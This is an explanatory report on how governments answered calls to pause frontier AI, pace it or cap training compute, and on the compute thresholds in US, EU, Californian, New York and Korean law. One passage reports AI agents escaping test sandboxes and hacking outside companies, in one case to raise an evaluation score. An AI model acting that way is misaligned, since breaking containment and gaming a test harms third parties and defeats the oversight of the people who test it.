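# Official government positions on pausing frontier AI and capping training compute

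## What governments have been asked to do, and how to read their answers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. General-purpose models can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks across many fields, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job, such as recognising faces. A few companies build the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States and several firms in China. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have asked governments to halt, slow or limit frontier development because they fear it could produce systems that people cannot control. In 2026, the heads of some of the companies building these models joined these calls, citing the same fear. Governments have replied in statutes, speeches, summit texts and social-media posts, and sometimes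 have not replied.

Many of the proposals are based on training compute. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The figure 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, recurs in legislation. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 300 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days.

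Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, and a run of this size needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Anthropic has proposed rules based on compute thresholds, but The Decoder reported that the company eventually wants to move to capability-based criteria because it expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall.

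### Five requests that share a headline

The term "AI slowdown" in a headline can refer to any of five policies. If a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, what happens to that run depends on which policy its government has adopted.

A pause, or moratorium, prevents developers from training AI systems beyond a stated level of capability or scale, for a fixed or open-ended time. Work below that level continues. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), staff of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the best-known pause letter, denied that they wanted to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. In September 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, likewise said companies should stop work on only the most advanced systems until the federal government has an agency to oversee them, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

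Under a conditional halt, a training run can begin, but a company or state commits in advance to stop development or release if a stated danger appears or a safeguard is missing. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on a scheme of this kind for AI developers, distinguishes it from the 2023 calls for a moratorium, which were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that the leading laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Act, a version of this idea that US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

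Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development by agreement, without necessarily stopping it, either by delaying a training run or by making the company wait between steps. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as control over when AIs beyond a given capability level are created in a given jurisdiction. Others use the word far more loosely. An opinion piece in Observer, *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), takes it to mean slower release, with research and investment continuing at full speed while companies hold back finished models for testing, as drug makers do. That reading leaves out the danger that most worries many advocates of pacing, that AI systems will speed up the development of their own successors inside the laboratory before anything is released. When a minister speaks favourably of pacing, it therefore matters whether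 the minister means slower development or only slower release.

A compute cap is a legal ceiling on training compute that no developer may exceed. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could not lawfully train a model with more compute than that. A compute threshold at the same number would allow the larger training run but attach extra duties to it, such as reporting or testing. The two are easy to confuse because both appear in legal texts as a number of FLOP. Several jurisdictions have thresholds in law.

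A single bill can also combine these measures. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. After that, developers of advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A ban on superintelligence itself, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be permanent.

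### What each appeal asked, and of whom

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March 2023, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. The letter said the pause should be verifiable, so that each party could check that the others were complying, but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, it did not explain how. It also gave no figure in FLOP. The letter refers to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", while the institute's explanation a few days later says "larger than GPT-4". A government drafting a law would have had to choose between the two, since a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one.

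The letter's signatories also endorsed an earlier remark by OpenAI that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. No other appeal covered here comes closer to a compute cap, but the remark concerns a rate of growth and an agreement among developers, not a legal ceiling. The signatories also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits and liability for harm, all of which a government could adopt without a pause.

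On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement doesn't propose a measure, set a deadline or address anyone in particular, so a head of government can agree with it and still refuse every policy described above.

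The superintelligence statement is almost as short and much more demanding. It became public in October 2025, although the Future of Life Institute's own list dates it to 22 September, and the institute's copy shows 134,015 signatories. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. In the terms used here, this is an open-ended moratorium at a level of capability. The statement doesn't appoint anyone to judge whether the two conditions have been met, and it isn't addressed to anyone, though only states could enforce such a ban. How much it would stop depends on when the development of superintelligence begins. Several companies name superintelligence as their goal, so a strict reader could apply the prohibition to their current work, while a lenient one could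 conclude that it doesn't cover any work yet.

The vocabulary became harder to follow on 29 September 2026, when the US federal government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official term for artificial intelligence in general. President Donald Trump had decided that AI had a branding problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. When American officials praise Super Intelligence, they now mean AI as a whole.

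The appeals of 2026 came after incidents with the companies' own AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents, programs that pursue a task with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. By mid-September it was also public that Anthropic's model Claude had broken out of a supposedly sealed test and into the systems of three real companies, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented further unauthorised actions by both firms' models, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*.

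On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published Pacing the Frontier (2026). One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked only the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need the option to buy time, they reasoned, but no company or country will slow down unless its rivals do.

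The employees asked for an option to slow AI development later, if at all. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Yet CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opened with staff urging Washington to slow the pace of development so that safety could catch up. Some signatories do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment beside the statement that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", whereas John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because coordination mechanisms might be needed. OpenAI, in a reply included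 in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Washington could grant the employees' request in full by funding research on verification, without delaying any model.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and he set out three steps, which need not come in strict order:

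1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult for competitors and needs government support.
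3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two would now be well spent.

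Amodei's sequel of 30 November made his request more like a bill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants the law to include an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. He prefers capability limits to compute caps. A qualified agency would set the limits, and developers could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching gains in safety, which amounts to a conditional halt. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

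Critics said Amodei's essay did not go far enough. Casar responded that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The blogger thezvi made a narrower complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: Amodei's point about authoritarian states is an argument against a one-sided pause, but it leaves unclear whether he would want a pause that bound everyone. The same complaint applies to many official statements.

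### How to grade an answer

This report gives a government's answer to each proposal one of five grades. The replies in the right-hand column are invented, and all respond to a request for a six-month pause.

| Grade | Meaning | A reply that would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Backs | Supports the proposal as made | "We will halt such training for six months." |
| Backs in part | Supports some of it, or a weaker form | "We would halt training if tests showed a danger." |
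| Declines | Does not take the proposal up | "Our priority is to test the models that exist." |
| Rejects | Argues against it | "A pause would hand the lead to our rivals." |
| Silent | Gives no official answer | |

This report grades each government separately on each proposal, since the same government can back pacing, reject a pause and say nothing about compute caps. A government's silence matters less if it was never asked. The employees wrote only to the US government in July 2026, so it would be odd to count the lack of a reply against Brazil or Japan.

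An official position is what a head of state or government, a minister or an authorised spokesperson says on behalf of the state, or what is written in a text the state has adopted. Advisers, legislators and state-backed newspapers do not count, because they cannot commit the government.

The case of Yassamin Ansari shows why a legislator's call for a pause should not be read as a government's position. On 4 November 2026, the day after elections that gave the Democrats both chambers of the US Congress, Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wrote on X that a pause on advanced AI development should top her party's agenda "on day 1", along with regulation and a ban on artificial superintelligence. She is one of 435 members of the House, she was writing about her party's programme, and Tom's Hardware noted that she held no committee leadership post. She was among the original sponsors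 of the Sanders–Casar bill, which had gone to committee in each chamber and had not become law. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explained that the new majority takes over only in 2027. Even then, a bill becomes an adopted text only if the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The adopted text in November was Trump's Executive Order 14409, which, according to The Standard, rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. Trump himself had dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown on 14 September. The American grade therefore rests on his words and his order, and Ansari's post does not change it.

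The same goes for state politicians. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI told the companies that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but they do not speak for the United States or for their own states' governments. Individual opponents of a slowdown do not speak for the government either. MeriTalk reported that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, took a line close to Trump's at the event where Casar called for a pause, but neither representative was stating the American position.

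## How governments answered the 2023 pause letter and extinction-risk statement

The pause letter became international news on 29 March 2023, and officials were answering questions about it the next day. No government covered here agreed to halt training for six months. Most officials who responded pointed to an existing policy.

### Replies to the pause letter

At the White House on 30 March, a reporter told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she replied that the administration had already addressed some of the challenges in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles from October 2022. She added that "a comprehensive process" was under way to make the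 federal government's approach to AI risks cohesive. The reporter then quoted an expert who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies him as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. There was laughter, and Jean-Pierre returned to the comprehensive process. She did not argue against a pause or use the word, so the White House's answer counts as "declines".

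On 4 May Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and President Joe Biden dropped in. Harris told them their companies had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility to make their products safe, but the administration did not ask any of the four to stop a training run. The same day, it announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, replied on the same day as Jean-Pierre and used the letter to promote its own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its 193 member states had adopted the recommendation unanimously in November 2021, sixteen months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Coordinates' *UNESCO calls on all Governments to implement Global Ethical Framework without delay* (2023) reprints the release, in which the agency urged countries to carry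 out the recommendation immediately and claimed that it "provides all the necessary safeguards". If that were true, a pause would be unnecessary, though UNESCO did not say so. Fox News' *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI* quotes the agency's head, Audrey Azoulay, as saying that "it is high time to implement the strategies and regulations". The release also slightly misstated the letter's request, describing it as a pause in training the most powerful systems, "including Chat GPT", which was already in public use, whereas the letter was about stronger models still to come.

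The British government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, so ministers can't have written it as an answer to the pause letter. They proposed that existing regulators apply five common principles, at first without any new law. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) called the government "keenly light touch" and contrasted its "pro-innovation" approach with the extinction warning that came two months later.

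India's statement can be misread as a refusal to pause because it came a week after the letter. On 5 April, the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the lower house of parliament in writing that the government was not considering "bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI, according to Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*. He acknowledged ethical concerns and risks, and said government agencies were working on standards for responsible AI. Vaishnaw was answering a member of parliament, Shyam Singh Yadav, who had asked whether the government meant to regulate AI. The public pressure that Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* mentioned came from Sridhar Vembu, head of the Indian software company Zoho, who had written to the government a few days earlier. India therefore took no position on the pause letter, although a government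 with no plan to regulate AI's growth would have been unlikely to agree to halt it. Two months later, the ministry indicated that it would regulate AI through a planned Digital India Act, which Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) described as a U-turn.

Japan gave ChatGPT a guarded welcome. On 10 April, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and discussed the merits of AI and risks such as loss of privacy and copyright infringement, according to Arab News (2023). Altman also talked about opening an office in Tokyo before he left. Shortly before the meeting, the government's chief spokesman, Hirokazu Matsuno, had said that Japan would consider using tools like ChatGPT in government if it could resolve privacy and cybersecurity concerns. He hoped they would lighten civil servants' workload, as Komiya and Sugiyama reported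 for Reuters. Asked about Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Matsuno said only that Japan was aware of what other countries were doing. He does not appear to have said anything about a pause.

The fullest response to the letter came from twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), who could not speak for a government. On 17 April the group, which included the two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, published its own call to action on "very powerful AI". They wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", and that they agreed with its core message, which they described as the need for "significant political attention". This description leaves out the pause that the letter's title calls for. One of the lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation,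 calls for summit on emerging tech*.

Instead of a pause, the twelve MEPs promised rules in the AI Act written specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many products. They asked the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Biden to convene a global summit to agree on preliminary principles. They came nearest to asking for a slowdown when they invited "other countries, including non-democratic ones", to exercise "restraint and responsibility" in pursuing powerful AI. They asked democratic countries to reflect on systems of governance and support. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* lists signatories from the centre-right, the centre-left, the Greens and the conservative ECR group, and the liberals signed too. The pause letter had therefore reached members across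 most of the Parliament, but their response did not commit the Parliament or the EU.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy was the only country where the authorities stopped an AI service in those weeks. On 31 March its data protection authority, the Garante, announced an urgent order against OpenAI, which responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy. The next day, Scudiero (2023) wrote in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* that the authority had in effect adopted the letter's request for a moratorium, and remarked on the unexpected agreement between Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, and the Garante's president.

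The dates explain the confusion. The order became public two days after the letter. But the Garante acted after a report on 20 March of a data breach that had exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, and that was more than a week before the letter made news. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, set out the four findings behind the order:

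- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting and processing their personal data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's answers about people did not always match the facts.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms required them to be at least 13.

Each finding rests on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which allows an authority to temporarily limit the processing of personal data. The Garante used that power only for ChatGPT and only for people in Italy.

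The terms for lifting the order make its purpose clearer. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, give people a way to object and to have errors corrected or deleted, base its use of users' data on consent or legitimate interest instead of contract, and add an age gate. The two later conditions were a plan for age verification and a public information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

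None of the nine relates to a model's capability or the compute used to train it. OpenAI could have trained a far larger model during those four weeks without breaching the order, so long as it left out the personal data of people in Italy. An age gate would not have addressed a pause-letter signatory's fear of losing control over AI. The Garante said it had nothing against progress but would not accept innovation at the expense of people's rights, according to BIIA's *Elon Musk's open letter and the Italian ban of ChatGPT*.

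### Leaders take up the extinction warning

Governments were more receptive to the one-sentence statement of 30 May. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) contains their joint statement. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", The Independent reported. All three executives signed the 30 May statement, and Sunak responded that he was "looking very carefully" at the risk of extinction, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He also said that AI could "clearly" bring massive benefits. In early June he went to Washington to present Britain as a leader in AI regulation, and announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety.

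In a speech on 26 October, Sunak adopted the extinction-risk statement almost word for word and announced an AI safety institute. WebJosh's *Rishi Sunak Says AI "Could Make It Easier To Build Chemical Weapons"*, relaying the BBC, reports that he also warned against rushing to regulate a technology before fully understanding it. His argument has some force, since a badly aimed law could miss the real danger and be hard to correct, and a state that can't test models can't tell which ones to restrict. The pause letter's signatories also thought AI was poorly understood, but they concluded that developers should stop until they understood more. Sunak's approach let training continue while the state learned. It depends on the state learning faster than the models improve, and he offered no fallback if it did not.

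In her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) quoted the extinction-risk statement in full. She said that hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts had "warned us" and that there was "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly". She then proposed swift adoption of the AI Act, which she called a "pro-innovation" law, and an international scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, the body that assesses climate science. She also proposed opening Europe's public supercomputers to AI start-ups so that they could train their models.

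Von der Leyen evidently saw no contradiction between regulating AI and building it, and she treated the warning as an argument for regulation. At the G20 summit three days earlier, she had remarked that the people who build AI were themselves asking politicians for rules (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). The EU's answer to the extinction statement is therefore classed as "backs", as is Britain's, though neither government mentioned a halt in its answer.

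### The Hiroshima process and the Bletchley declaration

Governments also worked together on AI that year, and the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the subject in July. The G7 leaders had started the Hiroshima AI process at their summit in Japan in May, ten days before the extinction statement. On 30 October they published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The voluntary code calls for developers to test for risks before and after release, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and invest in security.

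In the furthest-reaching passage of the Hiroshima principles, the G7 stated that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. This wording resembles a conditional halt on both development and release. But the G7 did not define a substantial risk, appoint anyone to identify one or attach a penalty, so each company decides for itself when it should stop. On the day the G7 released the principles, Biden signed an executive order that included reporting duties above a compute threshold.

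The Bletchley summit opened two days later, on 1 November. Sunak had been pressing the participating states to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", as *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported in October. The Bletchley Declaration adopted similar wording. It does not use the word "extinction", but it recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. The EU and 28 countries endorsed it, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan and Italy.

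The signatories made modest commitments. They agreed to identify AI safety risks of shared concern, build a scientific understanding of them, and develop their own risk-based policies, which might differ by country. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce the risks.

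No signatory of the Bletchley Declaration committed to pause training, cap compute, license developers or accept inspection by another state. The declaration has no legal force, so a state that ignored it would face embarrassment at most. But China and the United States both signed its description of the danger, at the first summit on AI safety.

At the November summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that states should have a role in testing new models before and after release. The hosts asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had signed the pause letter in March and later the extinction statement, to lead an international report for governments on the science of AI safety.

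### Whether the appeals changed anything

The complaint that governments ignored the letter is correct about its request. By the end of September, the six months that the signatories wanted had run out, and no government had imposed the moratorium they asked for as a fallback. But officials did pay attention to the letter, with the White House and UNESCO responding within a day.

The best evidence that the appeals did set the agenda comes from Britain. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, thought the warnings about an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action, and Verdict (2023) described a "hasty reversal" of his welcoming stance. But Verdict credited the G7's discussions as well as the extinction statement, and Sunak had talked to the three chief executives about existential threats before they signed it. The statement may have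 given him public backing for a course suggested in private meetings.

ChatGPT makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the appeals. OpenAI had released it in November 2022, and by the spring of 2023 every government had a reason to think about AI regardless of the letter. The twelve European legislators wrote that "the recent advent of and widespread public access to powerful AI" had made them reconsider their work, and mentioned the pause letter only afterwards. Their two main demands were later met. In November 2023 Sunak hosted the summit they had asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene, and in December 2023 the EU's negotiators agreed to include rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. But EU governments had already proposed provisions on such models in December 2022, before the letter.

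## Compute thresholds in law, and why none of them is a cap

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have since written similar thresholds into law. A developer that exceeds one of these thresholds takes on extra duties but may continue training. New York's law comes closest to a ban, but it only forbids developing a model before filing a form.

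| Law | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 | None | None in the reporting section |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
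| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and two other criteria | In force since January 2026, with most fines on hold | 24 hours | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

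### What each law requires

Biden's order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start collecting reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these by the harm they could do, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Each company had to report its current and planned training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations until the commerce secretary defined better technical conditions (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Nothing in the section allowed the government to refuse a training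 run.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Under his own Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, agencies instead use classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether the order covers it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers can then volunteer the model for a 30-day government review before they share it with other trusted partners. The research service's account of the order gives no compute figure.

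The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria reproduced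 in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, such as the model's number of parameters and the size or quality of its training data.

None of this stops a training run. The Act regulates only models that a company places on the EU market, and according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. A company that trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and kept it out of Europe would have no obligations to the Commission. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model only once it is on the market.

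California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers anyone who starts training a general-purpose model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, so it can apply to a company before its model exists. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and must report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause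 more than $1 billion in damage. These larger companies must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 could support a conditional halt, but only if a company wrote one for itself. If a large developer promised in its framework to stop training when a model failed a given safety test, and then kept training, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. But the law doesn't require such a promise. It requires the framework to cover how the company reviews risks when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, when most of the training is over. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Legislators had reduced the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The European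 Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at tens of millions of euros, so $1 million is small compared with the cost of a run ten times that size.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and for fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The bill did not restrict training either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. It drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.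 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the changes as bringing the law closer to California's.

Under the replacement text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer can train a model of any size once it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the supervising office's costs. Without a current statement and payment, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but need not describe the model. The section gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

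In South Korea, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is only one of three criteria a model must meet before the safety duties apply. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the model must also represent the state of the art and have the potential to affect life, safety or fundamental rights widely. A very large model that had fallen behind its rivals would therefore be exempt. The developer of a covered model must run a risk-management programme over the model's whole life and send the science ministry documents on its safety measures within three months of finding that the model qualifies. After a safety incident, the developer must tell the ministry within 24 hours, send a first report on its response within seven days and report how it resolved the problem within 15 days.

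The Korean minister can order a company to cease or correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order risks the 30-million-won fine, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. Crossing 10²⁶ is not a violation, so it cannot by itself lead to such an order. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a current grace period of at least a year in which the ministry generally defers investigations and fines, except after serious harm such as loss of life. Officials have said they may extend the grace period, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

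### How long it takes to reach the line

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume that each sustains about 3.5 × 10¹⁴. Together they perform 100,000 × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

At 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, the cluster would take about 33 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. It would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over three days, and the 10²³ threshold that Biden's order set for biological models in 48 minutes. The cluster's peak speed is 10²⁰ operations a second, the level at which the order required owners to report a cluster.

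Outsiders' published estimates put the training compute of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. These estimates could be well off. Training GPT-4 on the cluster above would take about a week, and training Grok 4 would take about five and a half months.

A cap at 10²⁵ operations would have stopped GPT-4 halfway through its training and Grok 4 a fiftieth of the way through. A cap at 10²⁶ would have allowed GPT-4, and even a model trained with five times as much compute, but stopped Grok 4 a fifth of the way through. The thresholds that legislators adopted would have let developers finish training either model.

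The choice of number therefore matters far more for a cap than for a threshold. The 10²⁵ figure in the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with as little as half the estimated compute of GPT-4, a model from March 2023. The pause letter of that month asked developers not to go beyond GPT-4, whereas a cap at 10²⁵ in 2026 would require them to return to less compute than GPT-4 is estimated to have used.

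### Why officials count compute

Officials count compute partly because developers can estimate it in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the AI Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), providers can know before they finish a model that it will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders can estimate a company's total compute from its chips and electricity use but can't easily tell how much of it went into one model.

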